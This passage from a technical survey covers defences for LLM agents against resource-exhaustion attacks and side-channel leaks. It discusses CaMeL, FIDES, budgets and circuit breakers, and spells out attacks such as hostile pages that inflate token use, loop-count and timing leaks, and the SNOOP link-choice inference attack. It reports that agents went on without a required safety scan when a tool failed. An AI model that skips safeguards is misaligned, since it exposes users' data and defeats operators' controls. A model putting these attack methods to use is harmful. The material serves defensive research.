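*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, possibly after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT can reject the plan at the start and prompt the privileged model to repair it.

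CaMeL's plans also exclude loops that repeat until some condition changes, which removes a common source of endless retries. With CaMeLoT, an operator can add a rule that every path through the plan must reach its end. But CaMeLoT represents a loop as a choice between another round and leaving, without counting the rounds, so it can't distinguish a plan that ends after three rounds from one that ends after 3,000.

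### The cost attacks that remain

Even when an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted data can determine how much work it takes. Suppose the plan is to load every page that a search returns and extract its cancellation terms. If an attacker's search tool returns 3,000 results, the interpreter carries out 3,000 permitted steps. With FIDES, the model might query the quarantined model after each page to check whether there are more terms to read. Each answer is a single bit, but a "yes" after every page is enough to keep the agent running.

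The quarantined model can also waste tokens on its own, because a fixed output format doesn't limit how long it reasons before answering. A page containing a decoy problem could still make it generate thousands of reasoning tokens. Willison notes that a smaller, cheaper model can do this job, which would lower the price of those tokens without limiting their number.

Malicious tools and skills are a different problem because both systems have to trust some of their inputs. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions and the agent's configuration are trustworthy. If a malicious tool's description requires five preparatory calls, or an installed skill includes six rounds of checking, the model may write these steps into the plan before any untrusted data arrive.

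Costa and colleagues list higher running costs among an attacker's possible goals, but their formal model leaves cost out. It defines a task by the tool calls and final answer that solve it, and allows any number of model queries in between. A run with two queries therefore counts as the same solution as a run with 2,000, and the policies treat queries as inconsequential.

How much a fixed plan helps also depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of steps depends on what the agent finds. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its messaging tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Open-ended research is data-dependent almost by definition, so fixed plans help it least, even though it is the kind of task most exposed to sources that keep adding work.

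A rule such as "load at most 20 pages" would close much of this gap, but it applies to a whole run. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such policies can't naturally express requirements on a whole run. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily record all actions and check rules against the full sequence. FIDES could then enforce a budget, though someone would have to choose the limit.

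### Loop counts, errors and delays

CaMeL's rules for data also leave side channels open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes three but doesn't measure how much any of them leaks in practice.

The number of times a loop runs can reveal a private number. Suppose the user's calendar contains n hospital appointments, and the plan checks the hotel's availability page once for each:

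```
for appointment in hospital_appointments:
    load_page(availability_page)
```

The address is the same every time and contains nothing from the calendar, so a policy that checks the tool's inputs allows each request. The hotel's log then contains n requests. If n is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15, anyone who counts the requests in the log learns log₂ 16 = 4 bits of private information.

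Tallam and Miller suggest three remedies. One is to cap the number of rounds. With a cap of five, the hotel can still tell apart any number of appointments from 0 to 4, but every higher number looks the same. The average leak falls from 4 bits to about 1.6, but the agent skips some of the work for anyone with more than five appointments. Another remedy is to combine the requests into one. This hides the number of appointments as long as the agent sends the request even when there are none and the request's length doesn't grow with the number.

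The third remedy is a STRICT mode for any loop whose length depends on a secret. In this mode, the interpreter would block tool calls that change something, or ask the user to confirm them. Loading a page normally counts as reading, so STRICT mode would stop this leak only if the operator classified requests to outside servers as changes. The agent would then need the user's approval for a routine availability check.

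Errors can also leak information. A plan might load the hotel's page, look up the name of a hospital in the calendar entry and then load a second page. If the entry names no hospital and the program stops with an error, the hotel receives one request instead of two. Each run reveals one bit, so an attacker who could change the tested condition between runs might identify one of 1,024 values in ten runs. Tallam and Miller recommend that tools return errors as ordinary values, so that the program can take the same steps for the same length of time whether or not the lookup fails.

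A private value can also change how long a step takes. One suggested defence is to deny untrusted code access to a precise clock, which prevents code inside the system from measuring a delay and passing on what it learned. But an outside server, such as a hotel's, can still use its own clock to time the gap between two requests.

### Noninterference and its weaker forms

Noninterference is the formal property that would rule out all these leaks. It requires that private inputs have no effect on what an observer sees. Let d₁ and d₂ be two sets of starting data that agree on everything public but may differ in everything private, and let O(d) be what the observer sees when the agent starts with d. Noninterference then means:

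O(d₁) = O(d₂) for every such pair

How much this guarantees depends on what O includes. Weaker properties leave out some observations or compare fewer runs.

| Property | What must be the same when only private data differ | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Timing-sensitive noninterference | Every visible request, its content, order and time | Nothing that O includes |
| Timing-insensitive noninterference | Every visible request, its content and order | Delays |
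| Termination-insensitive noninterference | The visible results of runs that finish | Delays, and whether or where a run gets stuck |
| Explicit secrecy | The public effects of any given sequence of steps | Delays, and which sequence the agent follows |

Ignoring termination can let a program reveal a secret. For example, a program that publicly counts upwards and hangs when it reaches a secret number satisfies the termination-insensitive property because none of its runs finishes, but anyone watching the count learns the number.

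FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, but Costa and colleagues state that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions. They also place timing and packet length outside their model. The hotel's link for patients shows how such an inference can be possible without any fault in the software. The agent reads the calendar and then loads the link through a variable. Because the link came from the hotel's own public page, its label permits the hotel to see it, so the policy on permitted readers allows the request. The policy on trusted data doesn't apply if the operator treats loading a page as inconsequential.

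Each possible sequence of steps satisfies explicit secrecy on its own, because neither the request for the patients' page nor the request for the tourists' page has content that depends on the calendar. But explicit secrecy doesn't cover the agent's choice of page, and the agent requests the patients' page only if the trip is medical. Two calendars that differ only in the purpose of the trip lead to different requests, so noninterference fails and the hotel learns something about the user's health.

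Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference because it would be too restrictive. It would effectively forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read private data. The hotel agent could not search the web after opening the calendar, even though it needs the address in the calendar for the search. Tallam and Miller recommend a machine-checked proof of noninterference for CaMeL, with exceptions for approved channels, but the proof would cover timing only if its definition of O included time.

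### Four defences against SNOOP

SNOOP, the attack that infers a user's question from the links an agent chooses, offers a direct test of these limits. Liang and colleagues ran it against agents protected by four defences:

- Spotlighting, in the form of datamarking on every page and search result
- Firewalls, a pair of filters that removes suspected injections from tool results and unnecessary private details from outgoing searches and addresses
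- Task Shield, set to allow a search or page request with a score of at least 0.5
- FIDES, with the user's question and private data labelled confidential and web pages labelled untrusted

The table shows averages over four agents and three models. A readable path again means that the attacker could decode at least one choice.

| Defence | StackExchange: question F1 | iKAT: question F1 | iKAT: profile F1 | StackExchange: readable path | iKAT: readable path |
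|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 94% | 83% |
| Spotlighting | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 89% | 83% |
| Firewalls | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 87% | 80% |
| Task Shield | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 88% | 81% |
| FIDES | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 92% | 77% |

Most of the attack's effect remained under every defence. No defence lowered F1 by more than 0.03. If runs without a readable path count as zero, the largest drop for questions is about 0.07, to roughly 0.77 on StackExchange with Spotlighting or Firewalls.

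These results are consistent with what each defence checks. SNOOP's pages contain relevant references and no suspicious instructions, so Spotlighting has little to neutralise. Firewalls can remove private words from an address, but the address of a chosen link contains none. Task Shield approves the requests because they help answer the question.

The FIDES result needs more caution. Read strictly, its two policies would prevent an agent with a confidential question from sending almost any search query based on it to a public website. Yet agents in the test produced readable paths in 92% of StackExchange runs, so the policy must have permitted many outside requests. Liang and colleagues describe the labels but not the exact rule for these requests. They also acknowledge that adapting the defences to a new setting may have changed their effectiveness. The test is good evidence that the leak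 persists under a version of FIDES that allows web research. A stricter version might stop the leak but would probably also prevent the research.

CaMeL was not among the four. If its plan always loaded the first three search results, there would be no choice of links for SNOOP to exploit. A plan that chose links according to the user's needs would bring the problem back unless a policy blocked those requests.

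### What each kind of defence decides

An injected order can be visible in a single message, and a forbidden transfer can be visible in a single tool call. But excessive work may show up only in the total for a run, and a side-channel leak may show up only when someone compares runs with different private data. The last two rows of the table show what defences against these two problems need to check.

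| Defence | Object judged | Unit of decision | Evidence of attack | Guarantee available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and Spotlighting | Text | One page, message or tool result | Suspicious wording for filters; Spotlighting marks all untrusted text | None, only a measured success rate | Ordinary text creates extra work |
| Task Shield | Relevance to the user's goals | One instruction or tool call | A step that serves no goal | None, only a measured success rate | Relevant steps are too numerous or too revealing |
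| CaMeL and FIDES | Source and recipient of data | One tool call | An untrusted source or an unauthorised recipient | Data follow the permitted flows if labels and policies are correct | Untrusted data lengthen a loop, or private data determine a visible choice |
| Resource limits | Tokens, calls, time or money | A call or a whole run | Use above the limit | A maximum loss per run | A long legitimate task stops early |
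| Hiding observable behaviour | What an outsider can see | A comparison of runs with different private data | Often none in a single run | Noninterference for the signals covered | A signal outside the model still leaks |

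## Limits on tokens, tool calls and time

A budget can limit an agent's resource use without distinguishing attacks from legitimate tasks. An agent may load its two-hundredth page because a hostile site keeps supplying links or because the user's question is hard, and in either case the harness can count the pages and stop the agent. Budgets therefore also stop some legitimate tasks.

### Simple limits and the attacks they bound

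| Limit | Attack it bounds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | A decoy problem that makes the model reason at length | The same cost again on every later call |
| Size of a tool result | One oversized page or file | Many small additions that pile up in the context |
| Model and tool calls per run | Retry loops, and tools that spread one lookup over many calls | A few very expensive calls |
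| Depth of follow-up research | Sources that keep suggesting new topics | A very long list at the first level |
| Deadline | Tools that stall, and long reasoning | Fast or parallel work |
| Spending per run | Any of these attacks | Costs up to the limit |

An operator needs several of these limits together. A depth limit of three stops an agent after 155 calls if every page suggests five topics, but after 1,110 if every page suggests ten, so a call limit is also needed. A deadline restricts cost even less. In the 35 minutes that Chen and colleagues allow a run, a model generating 100 tokens a second could write 210,000 tokens, which would cost $4.20 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price. Each sub-agent working in parallel could add as much.

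The protected agent in Forcepoint's simulation had three safeguards at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered. According to SC Media, Forcepoint also recommends a hard spending cap on each account key. That cap limits the loss even if a developer forgets to set a limit in the harness.

### What agent frameworks limit by default

An agent framework may limit the number of steps by default without limiting spending. Pydantic AI's documentation lists a default limit of 50 model responses per run, but the limits on tool calls, tokens and cost are off until a developer sets them.

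OpenAI's *running agents* explains that a run in the Agents SDK ends with an error if it exceeds its maximum number of turns. A turn is one model call and any tool calls it requests. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party description of version 0.6.0 from November 2025, gives the default maximum as ten, though this may have changed since. LangGraph also stops a run with an error at a step limit, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains how to raise the limit.

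An agent can run up a large bill in 50 responses. The 20-turn example run costs $1.16 for input tokens on Opus 5.5 without caching. If it continued to turn 50, it would use 1.475 million input tokens and cost $5.90. If a malicious tool also added 2,700 tokens per turn, the run would use about 4.8 million input tokens and cost about $19.

A limit's effect also depends on what it counts and when the framework checks it. Pydantic AI's tool-call limit counts only successful calls, so a tool that keeps failing doesn't use it up, and the run continues until it reaches the 50-response limit. The framework checks token limits after each response, when the provider has already charged for any oversized request. A developer can have it count the tokens before sending a request, but this may require an extra call to the provider.

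### Why request limits, alerts and top-ups aren't enough

A token limit on each request doesn't cap the total for the run. In the example run with the 30,000-token page, no call contained more than 54,000 tokens. A limit of 60,000 per request would have allowed every call, although the run used 800,000 input tokens in total.

A limit on each run doesn't limit total daily spending. If 1,000 runs read the same hostile page, a cap of $5 per run still allows a loss of $5,000. Pydantic's *Spend* describes budgets for a run, a conversation, a day or a month, with optional separate counters for different customers. Without separate counters, one customer's agent could use up everyone's daily allowance on a hostile page. Programs on several machines also need a shared counter to enforce an overall limit. If ten of them each enforce a $100 daily limit on their own spending, they can spend $1,000 in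 total.

An alert reports the cost but doesn't stop the agent. In Pydantic's budgets, the warning level never blocks a request. Khan (2026) argues in *Token Budgets* that alerts and similar safeguards usually act only after the agent has committed to the spending. Khan collected 63 reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. The reports concern software failures. They don't show how common overspending is, because Khan selected projects and search terms connected with the problem.

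A prepaid balance limits spending only if it can run out. Suppose an account automatically buys another $50 of credit whenever the balance drops below $10. An agent that wastes $500 overnight triggers about ten purchases and never runs out of credit. To cap spending, the operator has to switch off automatic refills or limit their monthly total.

### Loop detectors and circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a run whose behaviour looks wrong, ideally well before it reaches a spending cap. Chen and colleagues built one that uses ordinary code to compare recent calls, their results and any confirmed changes in the application's records, looking for identical calls, repeated errors and long stretches without progress. A page that always returns the same false timeout should trigger it. A source that keeps suggesting new topics is harder to catch because every call differs, and a research task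 may not change any records that would show progress.

Prompt size is another signal of an attack. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the accumulating attack on live models, compared an alarm for sudden growth with a fixed limit of 20,000 tokens. A refined version of the alarm stopped the recorded attacks after 2.3 turns on average and let through about 5% of their total, compared with 4.7 turns and 26% for the fixed limit. The original alarm stopped two of 1,050 harmless runs, but the refined version and the fixed limit stopped none.

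An attacker who knows the alarm's threshold can stay just below it. Zhang and colleagues constructed a run whose prompt grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, while the alarm triggered only above 10,000. The run reached a separate ceiling on prompt size in turn three, at a cost of about ten cents. The harness therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as the alarm, which saves money on cruder attacks.

### Reserving a call's maximum cost

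Many harnesses check the budget before a call and record the call's cost afterwards. Pydantic warns that a request that exceeds the budget still completes, and that several runs can pass the check before any of them records its cost. Suppose an agent has spent $0.95 of a $1 budget when ten sub-agents each start a call that may cost up to $0.74. All ten pass the check, and the total could reach $8.35.

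The harness can prevent overspending by subtracting the most a call could cost from the budget before sending it, then returning what the call didn't use. It must check the budget and subtract from it in one indivisible step, or two agents could reserve the same money. In Khan's test, one agent divided its work among several others that shared a budget. A counter without this protection exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while a counter that handled one agent at a time never did.

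Reservations tie up money that the agent may not need. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. If an operator ran 1,000 sessions a day at an actual cost of $0.50 each, the average overestimate would tie up about $3,000 of a prepaid balance. Asking the provider for exact token counts brought the reservation close to the actual cost but delayed each call by about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

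The method also requires a reliable maximum. Khan says the output limits of some reasoning models don't count hidden reasoning tokens. An operator should check this with the provider, because a reservation that omits those tokens may be far too small.

### How Bounded Autonomy works

Bounded Autonomy, Chen and colleagues' system, combines reservations with control over retries and recovery. Its Host, the trusted part of the harness, keeps the budgets. All model and tool calls pass through a Gateway, and the agent has no account keys that would let it bypass the Gateway.

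Before a run, the Host loads a fixed plan of subtasks. For a flight cancellation, these might be to find the booking, check the fare rules, cancel the flight and issue the refund. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a test for completion that the agent can't see. The agent may change its approach within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks. The run then proceeds as follows:

1. When the Host has confirmed everything a subtask depends on, it grants the subtask a token budget. It does this only once, so the agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
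2. Before each model call, the Gateway counts the input tokens, adds the maximum output and reserves the total. It blocks the call if the budget can't cover it.
3. The Gateway sends the call. If it can't tell whether a failed call used tokens, it keeps the reservation and doesn't blindly send the call again.
4. The Gateway records the actual use, returns the rest of the reservation and checks the result before releasing it to the agent.
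5. The Host looks in the application's own records, such as the airline's bookings, to see whether the subtask is complete. It doesn't rely on a claim by the model or a tool.
6. Ordinary code turns the finished subtask's conversation into a short record of facts for the next one. Padding from earlier tool results therefore doesn't follow the agent through the whole run.

For example, a call with 24,000 input tokens and an output limit of 16,000 reserves 40,000 tokens. If the model generates 200 tokens, the Gateway records 24,200 and returns the unused 15,800.

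If a subtask uses up its budget or gets caught in a loop, the Host freezes it and may attempt a recovery. Recovery tokens come from a separate pool containing 10% of the run's total allowance. The whole run can make at most three recovery attempts, and nothing refills the pool, so an attacker can't gain tokens by causing another failure. The Host starts each attempt with a fresh context built from verified facts and the results of completed actions.

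### Why total use stays within the cap

Let H be the token cap for the whole run. At any moment:

H = S + P + A

S is the number of tokens already used, P is the number reserved for calls in progress, and A is the number still available, including the recovery pool. At the start, S and P are zero, so A equals H. When the Gateway reserves q tokens, it moves them from A to P. If the call then uses c tokens, the Gateway moves c from P to S and returns q − c to A.

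These transfers never change the sum. A can't become negative because the Gateway blocks any call it can't cover, and P can't become negative because no call uses more than its reservation. It follows that:

total use = S ≤ H

This guarantee holds no matter how often the agent retries or what the planted text contains. It requires that an attacker cannot change the Host or bypass the Gateway, that the Gateway counts input tokens correctly, and that the provider enforces the output limit and reports actual use truthfully. If the provider reports that a call used more than its reservation, the Gateway stops the run, and the guarantee no longer applies to that run.

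A token cap only loosely limits spending. On Opus 5.5, 500,000 tokens cost $2 as uncached input but $10 as output. Bounded Autonomy also leaves tool fees out of H, so a paid search service would need its own budget. Chen and colleagues set separate limits of 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds for each run, and 120 seconds for each tool call.

### Setting budgets from harmless runs

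A subtask's budget has to be large enough for legitimate work without letting an attacker waste many tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate it from harmless training tasks by calculating the smallest starting budget that would have let each subtask finish. This can be much more than the subtask used, because each call has to reserve its full output limit. A single call with 5,000 input and 200 output tokens uses 5,200, but needs a budget of 21,000 if the output limit is 16,000.

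They first set a baseline near the upper end of these requirements. For each task, they then calculate how far its most demanding subtask exceeded a baseline derived from other tasks. This difference is the task's score. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and select the one at this rank, rounding up:

rank = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

α is the share of tasks that may exceed the budget. With 40 tasks and α = 0.05, 41 × 0.95 = 38.95, so the rule selects the 39th smallest score. If the baseline is 30,000 tokens and that score is 12,000, the reference budget is 42,000. A 2% margin raises it to 42,840. If the subtask's first call would reserve more than 42,000 tokens, the Host starts from that larger amount instead.

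The rule uses n + 1 because a new task could fall into any of 41 positions among 40 sorted scores. If the new task resembles the old ones, each position is equally likely, and 39 of the 41 are at or below the 39th score, so coverage is 95.1%. With 18 tasks, even the highest score covers only 18 of 19 positions, or 94.7%, and the rule would require a 19th score that doesn't exist. The rule therefore needs at least 19 tasks at α = 0.05, and with exactly 19, the most demanding task sets the budget for all. Chen and colleagues do not claim guaranteed coverage for their version.

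The published experiment doesn't fully fit the rule. Chen and colleagues calibrated each of the five subject areas separately, but one of them, Mock, had only three training tasks, too few for the rule to produce a budget. The rule also gives every failed task an infinite score, so it can't produce a budget if even two of 40 tasks fail. In tests without an attack, Qwen failed 31% of retail tasks and 55% of banking tasks. If it failed the training tasks nearly as often, the rule would have produced no budget for those areas either. The paper doesn't explain where these budgets came from.

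### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of mostly customer-service tasks. The comparison agent had the same plan of subtasks, step limit and deadline, but no budgets, Gateway or recovery. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the strongest version of each attack.

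| Attack | Tokens, comparison agent | Tokens, Bounded Autonomy | Reduction | Tasks completed, comparison agent / Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | Bounded Autonomy 3 points lower |
| Four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% / 43% |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% / 48% |

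The largest saving may have come mostly from the Gateway's limit on the size of tool results, which the comparison agent lacked. As the added text grew from 64 to 512 KiB, Bounded Autonomy's token use stayed between 201,400 and 219,300. Cutting off tool results at a fixed size would produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues don't state the size limit or test it alone, so it's unclear how much the budgets and recovery contributed.

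The other two attacks are better tests of the full system, and its gains there were much smaller. Four added messages totaling 512 KiB of text increased the comparison agent's use by about 95,000 tokens. This is surprisingly little, since a single oversized tool result with 64 KiB of added text increased it by 106,000. The messages may not have stayed in the context for long, in which case the experiment understates the effect of persistent text. The five-point advantage under false timeouts amounts to about six tasks and could be chance.

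Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar. At the highest attack intensity, token use fell by about 74% for the oversized result, 14% for the added messages and 8% for the timeouts. Bounded Autonomy also completed fewer tasks than the comparison agent under the added messages and the timeouts at that intensity.

### When the cap ends the task

The main objection to a cap is that an attacker can use it to stop the agent's work. Suppose the 20-turn example run, which normally needs 290,000 input tokens, has a cap of 400,000. If the 30,000-token page arrives in turn three, the run has used 396,000 tokens after turn 12, and turn 13 would exceed the cap. The user has paid $1.58 for an unfinished task, when without the cap they would have paid $3.20 and received an answer.

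In the Bounded Autonomy experiment, the system with recovery switched off completed only 21% of tasks under added messages, 23% under oversized results and 31% under false timeouts, averaged over all attack strengths. The comparison agent, which had no token budget, still completed 57% under the strongest message attack and 43% under the strongest timeout attack. Budgets without recovery therefore caused more tasks to fail than the attacks did alone. Recovery raised the three averages to 58%, 64% and 55%, while using 19% to 39% of its token pool.

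An attacker can sometimes stop the work anyway. If a hotel's page fails to load, the agent can't report that hotel's cancellation terms. But if the whole run shares one budget, one hotel's page can prevent the agent from checking the others. Separate budgets for each hotel would limit the damage to that hotel. The harness can also limit the size of each page. If it shortens the planted page to 5,000 tokens, the example run needs 375,000 tokens and finishes under its cap.

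A cap can also rise as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues ran Mistral Small 4 on 24 harmless tasks, comparing a fixed limit of $0.10 with one that rose to $0.13 and $0.16 as software confirmed certain milestones. The agent completed 13 tasks with the fixed limit and 22 with the rising one. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents, but the cost per completed task fell from about 18 to 12 cents. They didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16, so the improvement may come only from the larger allowance. The milestones matter more under attack, because they should keep a run that only appears busy from getting the extra money.

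Fixed limits on steps can cause similar failures. In another test, 60 legitimate tasks each needed eight to twelve steps, and a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls stopped all of them at the sixth turn. When Zhang and colleagues made that limit depend on context growth, it stopped none of the tasks, although the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven.

Software can check an airline's database to verify that an agent has cancelled a booking, but it has no similar way to verify that an agent has read enough about a disease. Bounded Autonomy and rising limits both depend on verified progress, so they suit routine business tasks better than open-ended research.

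### Partial results and human approval

For research tasks, the harness can reserve enough of the budget for one final model call without tools. In the search for hotels in Lyon, the agent could then report the terms of two hotels and say it hadn't checked the third. With 24,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, that call would cost about 12 cents on Opus 5.5. The harness should remove oversized results before the call, because otherwise the attacker's text would be billed again as input.

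The application can also save the conversation when a budget blocks a request and resume from that point later, as Pydantic describes. This avoids paying for the same work again or repeating an action such as sending an email. However, the saved conversation may still contain the text that used up the budget. The fresh context in Bounded Autonomy avoids this problem, but the Host must identify which facts to keep.

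A person can decide whether to spend more on a task. In one of Pydantic's examples, the harness pauses when spending reaches 80% of the budget and waits for approval. This works if somebody is available, but a task that runs overnight may wait until morning. A hostile page could also trigger so many approval requests that users accept them without looking. Users could make better decisions if each request showed which page or tool caused the spending.

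Approving a larger allowance for one task can also raise the limit for others. In Pydantic's example, the new ceiling applies to every run that shares the budget, and nothing lowers it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues propose that the strictest applicable limit should prevail. A user could then set a lower limit for a task but couldn't exceed the operator's.

### Failing open or closed

The harness also needs a rule for checks that don't finish. It can fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which blocks the action. An attacker may be able to keep a check from finishing, for example by giving the checker text that slows it down or by using up the request allowance of a service that several applications share.

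Agents themselves sometimes fail open, meaning they continue without a required protection when a tool fails. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with a required protection, such as scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and made some of the tools fail. When they made the protective step fail, agents went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when they chose the failing step at random. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the requested task, so a check of the final result alone would have missed the problem.

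Their defence, ARGUS, checks the requirement at the sensitive action. The harness refuses an upload unless it has evidence of a valid scan of the current file, whichever tool the agent uses. The agent may still look for another scanner. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues found no lost protections in 576 runs with this enforcement, compared with 97 cases in 288 runs without it.

The right rule depends on what the action could damage:

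| Action when its check doesn't finish | Sensible rule | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A payment, deletion or message to an outsider | Block until the check finishes or a person decides | The task waits |
| An upload that requires a scan | Block, but allow an equivalent scan | A second scan takes time and money |
| Another model call when the spending counter is unavailable | Block | A fault in the counter stops every agent that uses it |
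| Loading a public page that needs no private data | Allow within the run's fixed limits | The agent may read text that a filter would have removed |
| Showing the user completed work | Allow, with a note about what is missing | The answer is incomplete |

Pydantic's spending budgets follow the rule in the third row and block a request if they can't read the counter. By the time they record a call's cost, the provider has already charged for the answer. If that recording fails, the run ends with an error by default, but a developer can choose to keep the answer and accept an incomplete count.

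Loading a page counts as low-risk in the table only if private data affects neither which page is loaded nor when a limit stops the run, since a website can observe both. For sensitive actions, Ma and colleagues treat stopping as the correct outcome when no safe route remains. In the Bounded Autonomy results, however, τ²-bench counts every unfinished task as a failure, even when the Host stopped the agent for a good reason.

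## Hiding timing, counts and choices from observers

A budget can stop a wasteful run, but a website can see when the agent stops sending requests. If private data affect that moment, the website can learn something about them. An operator can weaken a signal of this kind in three ways:

- Make the agent's visible behaviour the same whatever the private data contain. For example, the agent could load all three of the hotel's pages of terms for every user.
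- Add noise, such as random delays or requests for random pages, so that the signal is harder to read.
- Limit how many signals the agent can send, for example by allowing it only one choice of link per site.

### Why random delay only slows an attacker

Suppose the agent makes two requests to the hotel's site every morning. The gap between them is two seconds longer if the trip is for medical treatment. To hide the difference, the harness adds a random delay to the second request, uniformly distributed between 0 and 35 seconds. The delays have a standard deviation σ of about 10 seconds, five times the difference the hotel wants to detect.

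The hotel can average the gaps over n mornings. The standard deviation of that average is σ/√n, so the noise shrinks while the two-second difference stays the same. If both kinds of trip are equally likely and the hotel knows the usual gap for each, it can guess with the following accuracy:

| Mornings observed | Noise left in the average | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 seconds | 53% |
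| 25 | 2.0 seconds | 69% |
| 100 | 1.0 second | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 seconds | 98% |

Doubling the range of the delay forces the hotel to collect four times as many gaps, but it also doubles the average wait from 17.5 to 35 seconds. Random delays may be enough to protect a single search, but they protect a daily task much less, particularly if each run contains many gaps that depend on the same private fact.

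The hotel has a better method than averaging here. With an evenly spread delay, the shortest gaps can occur only if the trip is not medical. If it isn't, each morning has a 2 in 35 chance of producing such a gap, so over 50 mornings the hotel would detect a non-medical trip about 95% of the time.

### Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval

Liang and colleagues, who built SNOOP to infer private information from an agent's choice of links, propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR) as a defence. It changes the software that loads web pages and leaves the model's reasoning alone:

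1. When the agent opens an outside page, the software downloads everything the page links to, up to a fixed budget, and stores it locally. The user's question, the agent's memory and the current subtask have no influence on what it downloads.
2. The agent reads and chooses among the stored copies. The links lead to these copies, so its choices send no requests to the website.
3. If the agent needs something outside the store, the software mixes that request with others that it has picked independently. It sends the batch in random order and stores the results.

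With SOR, the hotel would see requests for the business, tourist and patient pages from every visitor's agent. The agent would then open the patients' page on its own machine.

The tests used the same four agents and three models as the earlier SNOOP experiments.

| Target | Precision, without / with SOR | Recall, without / with SOR | F1, without / with SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions | 0.87 / 0.29 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.39 |
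| iKAT user profiles | 0.75 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.39 |

F1 for iKAT questions fell from 0.79 to 0.30. This drop is much larger than the four existing defences achieved, but it comes entirely from lower precision. The attacker still recovers almost all the true items, mixed with many false ones. For a question with five concepts, the average scores imply a list of about 16 guesses, four or five of them correct. The attacker learns little from such a list about what the user wants to know, but it could still harm someone if an employer or insurer acted on one diagnosis on it.

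Even with SOR, observers can still reconstruct questions better than they could by guessing. In a test on Codex with GPT-5.5, guessing from general information about the topic area, without any observed choices, gave an F1 of 0.13 on StackExchange and 0.12 on iKAT. Those scores count failed runs as zero, so the comparison is rough.

The added cost per question was mostly in page requests:

| Resource | StackExchange, without / with SOR | iKAT, without / with SOR |
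|---|---|---|
| Page requests | 6.5 / 27.9 | 5.9 / 26.4 |
| Model tokens | 23,800 / 31,300 | 27,800 / 31,800 |
| Model time | 224 / 285 seconds | 173 / 223 seconds |

SOR's overhead may be higher in practice. The request counts without SOR match the average number of SNOOP's probes, so they probably come from the attacker's own pages, which have few links, while a news site may link to hundreds of pages. The agents also loaded saved copies of websites, which hides the delay of downloading four times as many pages from the live web. Liang and colleagues give no figure for answer quality under SOR. The agent can still reach the pages it needs, so its answers may not suffer, but that needs testing.

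They also ran SNOOP without adapting it to the defence. An attacker who knows about SOR could concentrate on the mixed batches in the third step. Suppose a site covers 16 topics and publishes new pages on each of them every day. Each day the software requests a page on the topic the agent needs and pages on three random topics from the other 15. The needed topic appears in every batch, while each decoy from the first day has a one in five chance of reappearing on each later day. After two days, an average of 0.6 decoy topics have appeared in both batches, and after three days only 0.12 have appeared in all three. The software could prevent this by keeping the same decoy topics for as long as the user's need lasts.

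### Releasing requests on a fixed schedule

SOR can hide which page an agent requests while still revealing when the agent makes the request. A fixed schedule removes the timing signal by releasing requests at set times, however long the agent took to prepare them.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) compares two ways to hide timing in an agent's outgoing messages. Rounding each sending time to a fixed grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, because a small difference can still push a message into the next slot. Paced release, which keeps consecutive messages at least a set interval apart, let no measurable information through when the sender tried to signal with short gaps.

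Paced release doesn't hide long silences, however. If the interval is 30 seconds and the agent sometimes needs 90 to produce its next request, the observer sees two empty slots unless the harness fills them with dummy requests. Metere's monitor can send such cover traffic but leaves it off by default because it is intrusive. Paced release can also slow the agent, since 20 requests at 30-second intervals take about ten minutes even if the agent could have finished in two.

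### Predictive mitigation and its leakage bound

A schedule can also adapt to the work while limiting what each adjustment reveals. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) placed a timing mitigator between a system and its observer. The mitigator delays outputs so that their timing reveals no more than a chosen amount of information, though lowering that amount makes the system slower.

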